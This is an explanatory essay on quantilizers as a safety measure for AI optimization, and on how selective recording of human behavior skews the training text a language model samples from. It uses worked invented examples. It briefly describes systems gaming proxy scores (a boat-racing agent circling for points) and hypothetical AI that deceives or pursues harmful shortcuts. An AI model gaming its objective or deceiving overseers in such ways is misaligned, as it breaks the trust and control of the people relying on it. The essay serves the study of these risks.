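# How publication and survival decide which human behavior becomes training text

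## Quantilizers and the language model as a stand-in for human behavior

A language model is a program that generates text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a training corpus, a very large collection of web pages, books, articles and computer code, most of which people wrote. Some researchers therefore treat a language model as a source of information about how people behave. But a corpus contains only the behavior that someone wrote down, published and preserved. Most of what people do is never recorded this way, and the rest is far from a random sample.

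The difference matters to AI safety proposals that would keep a powerful system close to what people ordinarily do. One of these is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 workshop paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. A quantilizer samples at random from the best-scoring fraction q of a trusted distribution of actions instead of taking the single best action. It comes with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee is only as good as the trusted distribution. Human behavior is the usual candidate for that distribution, and a language model is the most obvious large source of it.

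### Why maximizing a proxy score goes wrong

Designers can seldom write down everything they want from a system, so they give it a proxy score, an imperfect measure of success that is easier to compute. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, lists some of the results. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners got its highest score by circling to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures evolved for fast walking grew very long legs and fell over, which counted as speed.

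The general pattern is called Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Taylor illustrates this with a paperclip factory in her post *Another view of quantilizers* (2016). Among ordinary factories, those with higher output tend to be more useful to their owners, but a factory with extremely high output is probably doing something its owner would hate. People trust output as a proxy because it is accurate for ordinary factories, and a maximizer picks factories unlike those.

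How much harm optimizing a proxy does depends on the proxy's errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the critical factor is the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal. Roughly, if very large errors are vanishingly rare, an action with a very high score is probably good. If the tail is long, the highest scores are mostly error, and optimizing the measure further can make the real outcome worse.

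Language model developers face the same problem. In a GPT-3-era post on measuring Goodhart's law, OpenAI explained that it wanted to optimize qualities such as helpfulness, which people can judge only by checking responses carefully. It therefore trained a second model to predict human preferences and used those predictions as the objective, but warned against optimizing such a stand-in too much.

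### A ten-action example

Taylor's remedy is to optimize less hard. A q-quantilizer starts from a trusted base distribution of actions and ranks the actions by proxy score. It keeps the best-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution, then picks one of them at random in proportion to its original probability. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks toward zero, it approaches a maximizer over the actions the base distribution contains.

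In an invented example, a hundred shopkeepers each try to raise next month's takings, and between them they take ten different actions. The table ranks the actions from best to worst by takings, the proxy score, and gives the percentage chance of each action under four ways of choosing.

| Action | Base distribution | Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
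| Charge customers' cards twice | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Open a second stall | 4 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Stock a new line of goods | 5 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| Hold a sale | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay open later | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Advertise locally | 15 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Rearrange the window | 15 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Telephone regular customers | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change nothing | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Close for repairs | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

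One shopkeeper in a hundred commits fraud, and the fraud has the highest score. The maximizer commits it every time. The 0.1-quantilizer commits it one time in ten and otherwise opens a stall or stocks new goods. (At q = 0.5 the cut falls in the middle of "rearrange the window", so that action receives only the probability left over.)

The first property of a quantilizer, shown in the table, is that no action is more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. If D(a) is the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

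The second property follows from the first. Let an action's hidden cost, C(a), be the amount by which the proxy overstates its true value, and suppose for now that it is never negative. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is the sum of Q(a)C(a) over all actions. Since each Q(a) is at most D(a)/q, this sum is at most 1/q times the sum of D(a)C(a), which is the expected hidden cost of the base distribution. Suppose that double charging costs 1,000 in fines and lost business and that nothing else on the list has any hidden cost. The shopkeepers' average is then 10, the 0.5-quantilizer's is 20, the 0.1-quantilizer's is 100 and the maximizer's is 1,000. Both quantilizers reach the upper bound because double charging ranks first. If the hidden cost fell on closing for repairs instead, both would avoid it. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the general bound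 as at most 10 times the base distribution's cost for a 0.1-quantilizer and at most 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

### What the guarantee requires

Carey's restatement of the result makes its assumptions easier to see. An action's true performance is the sum of an explicit reward U (the proxy score) and an implicit reward I that the designer failed to write down. The base distribution comes from human demonstrations, which Carey calls "k-adequate" if their average implicit reward is at least −k. The idea is that a teacher who leaves a requirement out of the instructions must show it in practice. When the implicit reward is never positive, a q-quantilizer's expected true performance is at least its expected proxy score minus k/q, where k is 10 in the shop example.

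Adequacy concerns an average, so it allows for a demonstrator who sometimes misbehaves. It is also sensitive to rare disasters. An action that one person in a million takes, at a hidden cost of a billion, adds 1,000 to k. The value of k also has to be right for the distribution the quantilizer actually samples from.

The proof also needs an upper limit, c, on how much better an action can be than its score. These hidden benefits may have offset serious harms in the demonstrators' average, and a quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones. Carey's version of the theorem therefore subtracts a further (1 − q)c/q, which is nine times c at q = 0.1. If hidden harms and benefits are both unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If harms are limited but benefits are not, either imitation or outright maximization has a better guarantee than anything in between.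 When benefits are limited, quantilizing gives the best worst-case guarantee available. A strategy that gives any weight to an action outside the base distribution has no worst-case guarantee, because nothing in the demonstrations limits how harmful that action could be.

Carey tried the method on three small control tasks and games. In Mountain Car, where a car has to get out of a valley, the proxy was how far right the car stood. In Hopper, a one-legged walker, it was forward lean. In Video Pinball, it was the game's own score, and the true measure added a hidden penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three, a system that maximized the proxy exploited it and did badly on the true measure, and the quantilizers did better. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 was clearly better in Hopper, but quantilizers were somewhat worse in Mountain Car and in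 Video Pinball, the one game where the theorem applied. Carey points to two sources of error that the theorem doesn't cover: the quantilizers had access only to samples from the base distribution, and they only approximated the ideal quantilizer for it. With five training runs per condition, the experiments are weak evidence about larger systems, but both errors also arise when the base distribution comes from a language model.

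MIRI's announcement mentions two more weaknesses, which Taylor had identified herself. Quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition is a problem partly because a system that quantilizes three decisions separately at q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of three actions up to 1,000 times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

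### Human behavior as the base distribution

The base distribution can be any distribution whose average hidden cost is tolerable, whether or not it describes human behavior. MIRI's announcement suggests, as an example, weighting each action by the likelihood that a human would perform it, and this has been the standard example since.

Human behavior is an attractive starting point for a quantilizer because people observe countless requirements that no one states, so their actions already reflect the implicit part of the reward. Societies also already live with the average harm of ordinary conduct, whatever its exact size. And the strategies that worry safety researchers most are rare among people. MIRI's announcement gives the example of an AI system tasked with curing cancer, which might reduce cancer rates by increasing the rate of some other fatal illness. Hardly anyone who sets out to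 cure cancer does that, so a quantilizer over human actions would be unlikely to do it either, even if the proxy score favored it. The same goes for seizing resources, or for building a maximizer and handing it the job.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of intelligent agents, compares quantilizing to choosing at random from a large heap of apples that contains a single rotten one. It then raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. This is a serious difficulty because no one has a list of the things people do in a given situation and their probabilities, and no one could write one by hand for any interesting task.

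### Jermyn's proposal

Adam Jermyn addressed that difficulty in a July 2022 post, *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. He proposed training a generative model, one that produces new examples resembling its training data, on human text and using it to supply the distribution. The prompt describes the model as a good person who wants to accomplish some task, then introduces a description of how this person intends to do it. Each continuation is one sample from what a good human might do. Jermyn refers to the model as "GPT-N", a placeholder for a future model in OpenAI's series.

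To quantilize, one draws 1/q continuations and keeps the one with the best proxy score. This is slightly looser than Taylor's definition, since the best of ten samples lands in the top tenth only about 65% of the time. The bound still holds, because ten draws can make a continuation at most ten times as likely to be chosen. The user still has to supply the proxy score. One reader replied that records of people playing a video game come with scores, so a model could produce play from the top 5%, whereas internet text has at best implied labels, as when a passage is framed as prize-winning research.

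Jermyn does not think his own proposal gains much. The model might produce a person who merely believes himself to be good, which satisfies the prompt equally well. With a single sample, the system is about as safe as a random good person and no more powerful. It is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve quantum chemistry, because both are improbable under the base distribution. Prompting for an "extremely capable" person makes the system somewhat more powerful but also raises the odds of harm, for instance through a biologist whose beneficial technology also makes engineered pandemics easier. Drawing many samples increases both the power and the risk further. The best sample might come from a simulated biologist more able than any now alive, or from a simulated deceptive AI posing as a biologist. Jermyn also thinks the method takes a lot of computing power for what it delivers.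 Picking the best of about 1,000 samples amounts to roughly ten bits of selection, and he suspects that the same computing power would do more good in a larger model.

A reader objected that quantilizers were never meant to make generative models safer. They are meant, on this view, to be safer than other kinds of system when the training distribution is safe and the task needs only light filtering. The trade between power and safety then matters less than whether the distribution was safe to begin with. That seems right, because the guarantee only limits a quantilizer's expected harm to 1/q times that of the base distribution. Jermyn agreed with another reply that the guarantee fails unless each action's hidden harm has an upper limit. Carey's theorem instead allows a single action to be arbitrarily harmful, provided that the average harm over the base distribution is tolerable and hidden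 benefits have an upper limit. Jermyn's worry then applies to the average, which nobody has measured.

*Quantilization*, a reference page on LessWrong, which also carried the posts by Taylor and Jermyn, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a design one could build.

### People, text and model output

Jermyn's proposal moves from what humans do to what a model writes in a single step. Three different distributions are involved.

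Typical behavior, written H, is how often people in a given situation do each thing, whether or not anyone records it. The argument for human safety is about this distribution.

Recorded behavior (T) is how often each behavior appears in the text that reaches a training corpus. In the invented shops, twenty owners in a hundred change nothing, and few of them will write about it, while the one who charges cards twice may end up in the newspaper.

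The model's output measures how often a particular model, given a particular prompt, describes each behavior. It differs from T partly because the model has learned from a finite sample and predicts it imperfectly. The prompt also selects a special kind of text, a self-described good person's statement of intentions, which may differ from what that person does.

Jermyn's argument fits a pretrained model much better than it fits the assistants that most people use. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers adjust the model until it predicts the text of the corpus well. A model that has had only this stage is called a pretrained model, and its output approximates T. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, usually using human or automated ratings of its answers. Those ratings are a proxy score of the kind OpenAI described, so a post-trained model has already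 been optimized against a proxy before any quantilizer samples from it.

The 1/q bound holds relative to the model's output, because the samples come from that output. It applies to H only to the extent that the output matches H, and selective recording can make the two differ. Better pretraining does not fix this, because a larger model with more computing power gets closer to T. If T differs from H, a perfect predictor of the corpus reproduces the whole difference.

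"Typical" behavior in H means the whole set of frequencies with which owners choose each action, including the one in a hundred who cheats, because the cost guarantee depends on exactly how rare the costly actions are. It does not mean average behavior, since no shopkeeper can carry out the average of holding a sale and closing for repairs. It also does not mean the most common action, which in the example is to change nothing and which only one owner in five chooses.

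Those frequencies are defined only for a specified group of people, with specified knowledge, task and stakes. A very broad description mixes people who have little in common. A very narrow one leaves nothing to sample, because a good enough predictor, given every detail about one shopkeeper on one morning, would assign near certainty to a single action. Jermyn specifies a "good person who wants to accomplish" a task, while MIRI specifies "a human", which is a wider group with a different average hidden cost.

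Once someone has fixed the group and the situation, H is a definite quantity, but for most situations nobody has measured it. Developers do have plenty of T. A quantilizer that samples from a language model therefore relies on the assumption that, for the situation at hand, the frequencies in T are close enough to those in H to substitute for them.

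## How selective recording changes the frequencies of behavior

Whether T can stand in for H depends on how much the chance of reaching the corpus varies between behaviors. R. A. Fisher showed in 1934 that estimates go wrong when statisticians ignore how the data were collected, and C. R. Rao generalized the point in the 1960s. Rao (1984), in *Weighted Distributions Arising Out of Methods of Ascertainment*, mentions researchers who learn about family sizes from schoolchildren. A family with four children at school has four chances to enter such a sample and a childless couple has none, so families look larger than they are. *Uniform convergence of the empirical cumulative distribution function under informative selection* (2012) lists similar cases. Interviewers in a shopping mall are more likely to meet people who stay a long time, and wildlife surveyors notice large groups of animals more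 easily than small ones.

People seldom state what everyone knows, and they discuss unusual events at length. Linguists call this reporting bias. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) warns that, as a result, how often texts describe an event is not a reliable guide to how often it happens. The standard example is that the words "people murder" occur together more often than "people breathe".

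### From 10,000 acts to 300 records

Suppose 10,000 people in some situation each act cautiously, make an ordinary attempt or gamble. The table shows how many of them are recorded in a corpus. Its figures, and all the numbers calculated from them below, are invented for illustration.

| Behavior | Typical behavior, H | Instances | Recording probability, s | Records | Recorded behavior, T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
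| Cautious | 60% | 6,000 | 1% | 60 | 20% |
| Ordinary | 35% | 3,500 | 4% | 140 | 46.7% |
| Gamble | 5% | 500 | 20% | 100 | 33.3% |
| All | 100% | 10,000 | 3% | 300 | 100% |

One person in twenty gambles, but one record in three describes a gamble.

The general rule takes two steps. A randomly chosen instance is of behavior b and reaches the corpus with probability H(b)s(b). Adding this up over all behaviors gives s̄, the probability that an instance reaches the corpus at all, which is 3% here. The share of b among the instances that get there is therefore

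T(b) = H(b)s(b)/s̄.

This is Bayes' rule, where the evidence is that the behavior reached the corpus. Rao gives the same formula for any event whose probability of being recorded depends on the event itself. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*, applies it to evolution, with a type's fitness in place of s(b). *Mixture representations and Bayesian nonparametric inference for likelihood ratio ordered distributions* (2021) applies it to research, where studies with small p-values (results that chance alone would seldom produce) are probably more likely to be published.

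Recording thus multiplies each behavior's frequency by s(b)/s̄. Cautious acts appear in the record at a third of their true frequency, ordinary attempts at four-thirds, and gambles at 6.7 times. Ordinary attempts are overrepresented even though 96% of them leave no record, because the average instance of behavior is even less likely to leave one.

T depends only on the ratios between recording probabilities. If people wrote half as much about everything, each s(b) and s̄ would halve, and T would stay the same. A sparse record can therefore be accurate. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives an example in which two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and people pick each equally often. If a researcher keeps only the successes, they discard half the data, but the options' shares move only from 50% each to 49.5% and 50.5%.

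For the same reason, a bigger corpus does not help. Following ten million people instead of 10,000 would yield 300,000 records, a third of them still gambles. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in picture captions in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*. Almost any photograph shows one thing to the left of another or above it, but caption writers rarely say so. The researchers estimated that such descriptions made up about 0.1% of LAION, a collection of billions of captioned web images. Models trained on data of this kind did badly at spatial reasoning, and extrapolation suggested that one widely used model, CLIP, would need an unmanageable amount of data or number of parameters to match people. For the same pictures, some sets of instructions to caption writers produced two to three times as many mentions of counts and positions as others. Captions are very different from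 conduct, so the study is better evidence for how selective recording works than for how strong its effect is elsewhere.

The formula also cannot recover the real frequencies of behavior from T alone. The people in the table would leave behind a corpus with 20% cautious acts, 46.7% ordinary attempts and 33.3% gambles. People would leave behind the same corpus if those were the real shares of their behavior and 3% of each kind of act reached the corpus. *Bandwidth Selection for Weighted Kernel Density Estimation* (2007) makes the general point that a single biased sample cannot reveal both the population and the bias without further assumptions.

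### Five chances multiplied together

An act reaches a training corpus only if someone writes about it, someone publishes the account, a copy survives, a collector picks the copy up and the developers keep it. The recording probability is the product of the five chances:

s(b) = P(written) × P(published) × P(preserved) × P(collected) × P(kept).

Each chance applies only to instances of b that have passed all the earlier stages. Suppose people write only about gambles that paid off, and editors accept nearly all of these accounts but would reject most accounts of failed gambles. The chance of passing the second stage is then close to 100%. An estimate based on how editors would treat accounts of all gambles would be far too low, because it would again subtract the failed gambles, which the first stage had already removed.

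Mild preferences at several stages can multiply into a strong one. In the example, a gamble is 20 times as likely as a cautious act to reach the corpus. That would happen if people were 2.5 times as likely to write about gambles, if those accounts were twice as likely to be published, twice as likely to be preserved and twice as likely to be collected, and if developers treated both kinds alike, since 2.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 20. A ratio of about 1.82 at each of the five stages would give the same result.

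A later stage can also partly reverse the effect of an earlier one. If the developers kept gambles only half as often as everything else, s for gambles would fall to 10% and their share of T to 20%. A stage with the same pass rate for every behavior makes the corpus smaller without changing T, however low that rate is.

One complication in real text is copying. A striking story may appear on hundreds of websites, and T counts every appearance. The formula still works if the expected number of copies replaces s(b), because Rao's version allows any weight that is not negative. If every gamble that reached the corpus appeared there ten times, the weight for gambles would be 2 instead of 0.2, and gambles would make up 83% of T.

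An account may also misdescribe the act. Rao discusses events that change as they are recorded, under the name "damage models". For example, a gambler who later describes the bet as a careful plan adds to the cautious share of T. The recording probability covers only whether an act is recorded, so the calculations here don't include errors of description.

### How far T can drift from H

Since s(b) is a probability, it is at most 1, so T(b)/H(b) = s(b)/s̄ cannot exceed 1/s̄. With 3% of instances recorded, no behavior can be more than 33 times as common in the corpus as in life. Knowing the highest recording probability gives a lower limit. In the example that probability is 20%, so no behavior can be more than 0.20/0.03, or about 6.7, times as common in the corpus as in life. The gambles reach this limit.

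Another ceiling applies to the distribution as a whole. The usual measure of how far one distribution lies from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each behavior, take the logarithm of T(b)/H(b), then average these logarithms using the frequencies in T. With logarithms to base 2 the result is in bits:

0.2 × log₂(1/3) + 0.467 × log₂(4/3) + 0.333 × log₂(20/3) = 0.79 bits.

The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Frank explains it as the average weight of evidence that one observation provides for distinguishing them. At 0.79 bits, each record drawn from the corpus multiplies the odds in favor of T over H by a geometric average of about 1.7, so ten records typically multiply them by more than 200.

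Every logarithm in the average is at most log(1/s̄), so the divergence is too. In the example this limit is log₂(1/0.03), or 5.06 bits. A corpus could reach it only if it contained every instance of each behavior it covers. The example falls far short of the limit because most instances are lost for reasons that have little to do with which behavior they are. The corpus misses 97% of all instances, including 80% of the gambles.

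For most human activity, these ceilings are too high to be reassuring. If one act in a million leaves a public record, the first allows a behavior to become a million times as common in text as in life, and the second allows almost 20 bits. Copying weakens them further. With ten copies of each recorded gamble, the average weight is 0.12, which would put the first ceiling at 8.3, but gambles become 16.7 times as common. The ceiling on any one behavior is then the largest weight divided by the average weight, and there is no such ceiling if a story can be copied without limit.

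There is no limit in the other direction. A behavior's share can shrink by any factor, and a behavior with s(b) = 0 vanishes from T however common it is. In Rao's example from genetics, two parents can both carry the gene for albinism and have no albino children. A researcher who can identify carriers only through their albino children misses this couple and counts them among the normal families. If cautious acts left no trace in the running example, T would consist of 58% ordinary attempts and 42% gambles, and nothing in it would suggest that most people act cautiously. Reweighting the records cannot fix this. *Testing Independence under Biased Sampling* (2019) notes that the standard correction requires a positive chance of observing every kind of case.

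A language model does not have to reproduce every such gap. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical colors of objects. Text is misleading on this subject because writers mention colors mainly when they are unusual. Earlier studies had found that small models exaggerated this bias, but Liu and colleagues concluded that very large models, such as GPT-3 and PaLM, could overcome some forms of it. *Event knowledge in large language models* likewise describes models that partly generalize beyond the bias but still reflect it.

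These results show that a model can sometimes recover a fact that writers usually leave out, plausibly because the fact appears somewhere else. An encyclopedia, for example, gives the color of a ripe banana, but much less text gives the percentage of shopkeepers who changed nothing last month. Even a model that can correctly state that gambling is rare may describe gambles a third of the time when it continues a text, and a quantilizer samples from those continuations.

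### A quantilizer over H and over T

Suppose a 0.1-quantilizer's proxy score ranks gambles first, ordinary attempts second and cautious acts last. The quantilizer samples from the top tenth of H, which consists of all the gambles (5% of H) and an equal share of ordinary attempts. It therefore gambles half the time, which is ten times as often as people do and the most the guarantee allows.

Gambles make up a third of the training text distribution T and all of its top tenth. The quantilizer, which samples from that top tenth, therefore gambles every time. Humans gamble 5% of the time, so the quantilizer gambles at 20 times the human rate, exceeding the promised ceiling of ten times, or 50%.

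The theorem still holds relative to T, but the limit it gives is ten times a third, which is more than 100% and so rules out nothing. To get a limit in terms of human behavior, one has to multiply two factors, 1/q for the quantilizer and s(b)/s̄ for the recording. For gambles the product is 10 × 6.7, or about 67. With a recording rate of 3%, it can be as high as 333.

The distortion changed what the quantilizers did because the proxy score ranked the overrecorded behavior first. If it had ranked cautious acts first, both quantilizers would have acted cautiously every time, despite the distortion. Selective recording is a problem when the same features that get an act published also give it a high score, which is likely when publication and score both depend on visible success.

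### What selection does to average cost

The quantilizer's cost guarantee depends on the average hidden cost of the base distribution, so it matters whether T makes that average higher or lower. Write C(b) for the cost of behavior b. Its average over T is the sum of H(b)s(b)C(b)/s̄, which is the average of the product sC over H, divided by s̄. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Hence

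expected cost under T = expected cost under H + Cov(C, s)/s̄,

with the covariance taken over H. Frank gives this result for evolution, following George Price, as the change that selection makes in the average of any trait. *Learning 3D biophysical cell properties from 2D images and cell-population statistics* (2026) derives it for measurements on cells and adds a small numerical case. Four volumes of 70, 80, 100 and 110 femtoliters average 90, but if the largest counts four times as much as each of the others, the average becomes 98.6.

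If each gamble has a hidden cost of 10 and the other behaviors have none, the average cost under H is 0.05 × 10, or 0.5. The covariance is 0.05 × 10 × 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.03, or 0.085, and dividing it by 0.03 gives 2.83. Adding 0.5 gives an average cost under T of 3.33, nearly seven times as high. In Carey's theorem, k is therefore 0.5 for the people and 3.33 for the corpus. A designer who measured the people but sampled from the corpus would expect the 0.1-quantilizer to cost at most 5 per decision, but it would cost 10.

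The covariance can also be negative. Rao describes a collection of skulls from ancient graves in Africa. Anthropologists could measure the capacity of only the unbroken skulls, so researchers estimated the capacity of the broken ones from their length, breadth and height to find out whether breakage depended on size. In at least two collections, the unbroken skulls were smaller on average, so measuring only those made the population's heads look smaller than they were.

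Harmful behavior will often be underrecorded, as the large skulls were, because people hide it. Suppose gamblers kept quiet and only 0.5% of gambles reached the corpus. Gambles would then make up 1.2% of T, and the average cost would be 0.12 instead of 0.5. A 0.1-quantilizer over T would gamble 12% of the time instead of 50%, so selection would have made it safer. Selective recording therefore doesn't necessarily make a text-based quantilizer more dangerous than one based on real behavior. Its effect depends on whether harmful acts are more or less likely than others to reach the corpus, which may differ from one kind of harm to the next. Double charging, for example, may reach the newspapers if the police find out but otherwise leave no record.

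Even zero covariance would not make the corpus a faithful copy. *Learning 3D biophysical cell properties from 2D images and cell-population statistics* points out that selection can change the spread without changing the average. Suppose costs of 0, 5 and 10 occur in 25%, 50% and 25% of cases, and that both extremes are four times as likely as the middle to reach the corpus. The average stays at 5, but the extremes grow from half of all cases to four fifths, and the variance rises from 12.5 to 20. The guarantee uses only the average, so it would be unaffected, but the quantilizer's behavior within its limits could change because it samples from one end of the distribution.

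### Why a record of outstanding outcomes is full of gambles

So far we have assumed that each behavior has a fixed probability of being recorded. In practice, an act often reaches the corpus because of how it turned out. In those cases, s(b) is the probability that b ends well enough to be worth recording.

In another example with illustrative numbers, the outcomes of two acts follow normal distributions, or bell curves. The steady act is better on average, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The risky act has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. The table shows the chance that each act's outcome exceeds a threshold for recording.

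| Threshold | Steady act passes | Risky act passes | Risky relative to steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 50% | 0.6 |
| 1.5 | 31% | 31% | 1 |
| 3 | 2.3% | 16% | 7 |
| 5 | 0.003% | 4.8% | about 1,500 |

A result of 5 lies four standard deviations above the steady act's mean but only 1.67 above the risky act's. At a low threshold, the steady act is more likely to be recorded because its mean is higher. As the threshold rises, the risky act becomes more likely to be recorded because its results vary more, and its lower mean soon matters little. If only one person in a hundred chose the risky act, it would still account for 94% of the records above 5.

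Those records would also overstate what the risky act achieves. Its recorded outcomes average about 6.2, but its true average is 0. A reader would see that nearly everyone took the risk and that everyone who took it did very well.

Machine learning researchers met this problem when they trained programs to imitate past successes. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, built a small gambling task with three actions. One always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose on average, though one of them sometimes pays 1. Each action appears equally often in the training data. Among the attempts that earned exactly 1, two thirds took the sure payment and one third took the gamble, which loses 2.5 on average. A program that perfectly imitates these successes therefore earns an average of −0.17 per attempt, while always taking the sure payment would earn 1. More data does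 not help, because keeping only the successes still removes every failed gamble. In the experiment, a program told to aim for high returns scored about zero at best on this task. The researchers' own method, which judged attempts by the average result of similar attempts, scored 1.

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) showed in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* that labeling past attempts with their outcomes and then imitating them does not necessarily improve behavior.

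Recording only high results can help an imitator if the threshold isn't too high. Russo studied a choice among 100 options with payoffs between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine of them average 0.5, with results mostly near one extreme or the other, and the remaining one reliably yields about 0.9. Imitating only the results above a moderately high threshold works better than a milder form of selection, because the reliable option passes regularly and most of the others don't. At a still higher threshold, most of the results that pass come from the volatile options, and the imitator does worse than someone choosing at random. The contents of a corpus of successes therefore depend on how rare a success has to be before anyone writes about it. A story about a fund manager who made a fortune in one year has passed a very high threshold, while an account of a sound method that usually works only has to pass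 a low one.

Successes that depend on luck are also hard to repeat because, as Russo puts it, someone who imitates the actions behind them "cannot re-create the luck". This affects anyone who uses T as a guide to what works, including a designer whose proxy score comes from the outcomes the corpus reports. It does not affect how T is calculated, since T is a distribution of actions.

### Selection measured in bits

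Recording resembles a search because it makes some behaviors more common at the expense of others. A simple deliberate search is best-of-n, the method in Jermyn's proposal, which keeps the best-scoring of n samples. Under the standard formula, this moves the distribution by log(n) − (n − 1)/n nats, or 0.92 bits for n = 4. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this figure is only an upper limit and can be far too high when there are few possible outputs. In the running example, which has three behaviors, the best of four draws from H moves the distribution by 0.73 bits, slightly less than recording does.

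| Distribution | Cautious | Ordinary | Gamble | Bits from H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0 |
| T | 20% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 0.79 |
| Best of four, gambles ranked first | 13% | 68.5% | 18.5% | 0.73 |
| Best of four, cautious acts ranked first | 97.4% | 2.6% | under 0.001% | 0.58 |

In the example, the people who write, publish and collect text have together shifted the frequencies of behavior about as much as someone who drew four acts at random and kept the most daring. This selection is modest compared with picking the best of 1,000 samples, the case Jermyn discussed, which comes to about 8.5 bits by the same formula.

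Russo proves that when a program imitates only successful attempts, its success rate never falls, and that in a single decision the relative improvement equals the variance of the options' success rates divided by the square of their average. If success means reaching the corpus, the improvement is the variance of s over H, 0.00172, divided by 0.03 squared, which is 1.91. A perfect imitator of T should therefore reach the corpus 191% more often than a typical person, which matches their rates of 8.7% and 3%. A text-trained model has in effect been selected for doing things that get written down. Russo's guarantee doesn't extend to other kinds of success, so the same model may be better or worse than people at whatever they were trying to do.

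Equal numbers of bits can still have different effects. The last two rows of the table come from the same procedure with opposite rankings, and one nearly quadruples the gambles while the other nearly eliminates them. Frank makes this point about natural selection, where a measure in bits shows how much a population has changed but not what the change was for. A designer chooses the score that guides a deliberate search, but nobody chose the score that guides recording, which combines the habits of authors, editors, readers and archivists.

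A deliberate search also tends to achieve more for each bit of change from the original distribution. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) calculates that the best of n samples beats a single sample with probability n/(n + 1), or four times in five for n = 4. Any other method that stays equally close to the original distribution can raise that win rate by at most about one percentage point. This result covers how often the search wins, but not by how much. Recording is not comparably efficient for any goal a designer might care about, because much of its 0.79 bits of change may involve qualities unrelated to that goal.

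Recording can also remove a behavior entirely, whereas best-of-n never makes an action impossible, because all n samples might be that action. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) therefore gives a finite limit, n − 1 − log(n), for the divergence in the opposite direction, from the original distribution to the selected one. For recording, that divergence is infinite if any behavior has s(b) = 0.

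Selective recording also differs from deliberate search in its timing. A person who searches deliberately can compare what each action is expected to achieve before taking any of them. Recording usually happens after the result is known, so it selects for luck as well as judgment. A search can also build on what it finds by varying the best action so far and testing the variations. Russo shows that repeatedly imitating successes, with fresh attempts after every small update, amounts to REINFORCE, a standard algorithm for learning by trial and error. One pass of recording only changes the proportions of things people have already done and cannot add an act that nobody performed. But if people read about successful gambles and copy them, H itself begins to move toward T, and the process starts to resemble repeated search.

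## Actions and conversations that leave no public text

An act can reach a corpus only if someone puts it into words that strangers can read. Nobody has measured how often this happens for human behavior in general. A rough estimate is possible for conversation, because psychologists have counted the words people speak in a day and other researchers have estimated how much text there is.

### A day of talk and the whole web

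In *Are Women Really More Talkative Than Men*, Mehl, Vazire and colleagues (2007) had 396 people wear a voice recorder that sampled the sounds around them for several days. Women and men both spoke about 16,000 words a day. In *Are women really (not) more talkative than men?*, Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with 2,197 new participants from the United States, Switzerland, Serbia and Australia. The recorders switched on for short spells, often 30 seconds, and the wearers didn't know when. Transcribers wrote down only the wearer's words, and the researchers scaled up the count to estimate a daily total. For example, an average of 8 words per 30-second recording equals 960 words an hour, or 16,320 in a 17-hour waking day. The new participants averaged 12,792 words a day, although one man spoke about 62 and another 124,134.

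The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a projected world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026. If everyone talked as much as these participants, the world would produce

12,792 × 8.2 billion ≈ 105 trillion words a day.

Researchers usually measure text in tokens, the pieces a language model splits it into. A token is about 0.8 English words, so a day of talk is about 131 trillion tokens and a year is about 47,900 trillion.

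In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated how much text people have written. They estimated the number of pages in Google's index from the number of results it returned for words of known frequency, then multiplied that by the average amount of text on a page. For the whole web, including closed platforms such as Facebook, they added up the text internet users produce each year. The table compares their figures, which are mostly for 2024, with the speech estimate. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

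| Text | Trillions of tokens | Time the world takes to speak as much |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, total | 130 (100–260) | 1 day |
| Indexed web, total | 510 (130–2,100) | 4 days |
| Whole web, total | 3,100 (1,900–5,200) | 24 days |
| Uploads to the internet, one year | 180–500 | 1.4 to 3.8 days |
| Messages on Meta's apps, one year | 258 | 2 days |
| Email, one year | 625 | 5 days |

Common Crawl, the archive of web pages behind most open training sets, holds about as many words as people worldwide speak in a day. The largest training sets of 2024 contain roughly 10 to 15 trillion tokens, equivalent to about two or three hours of that speech.

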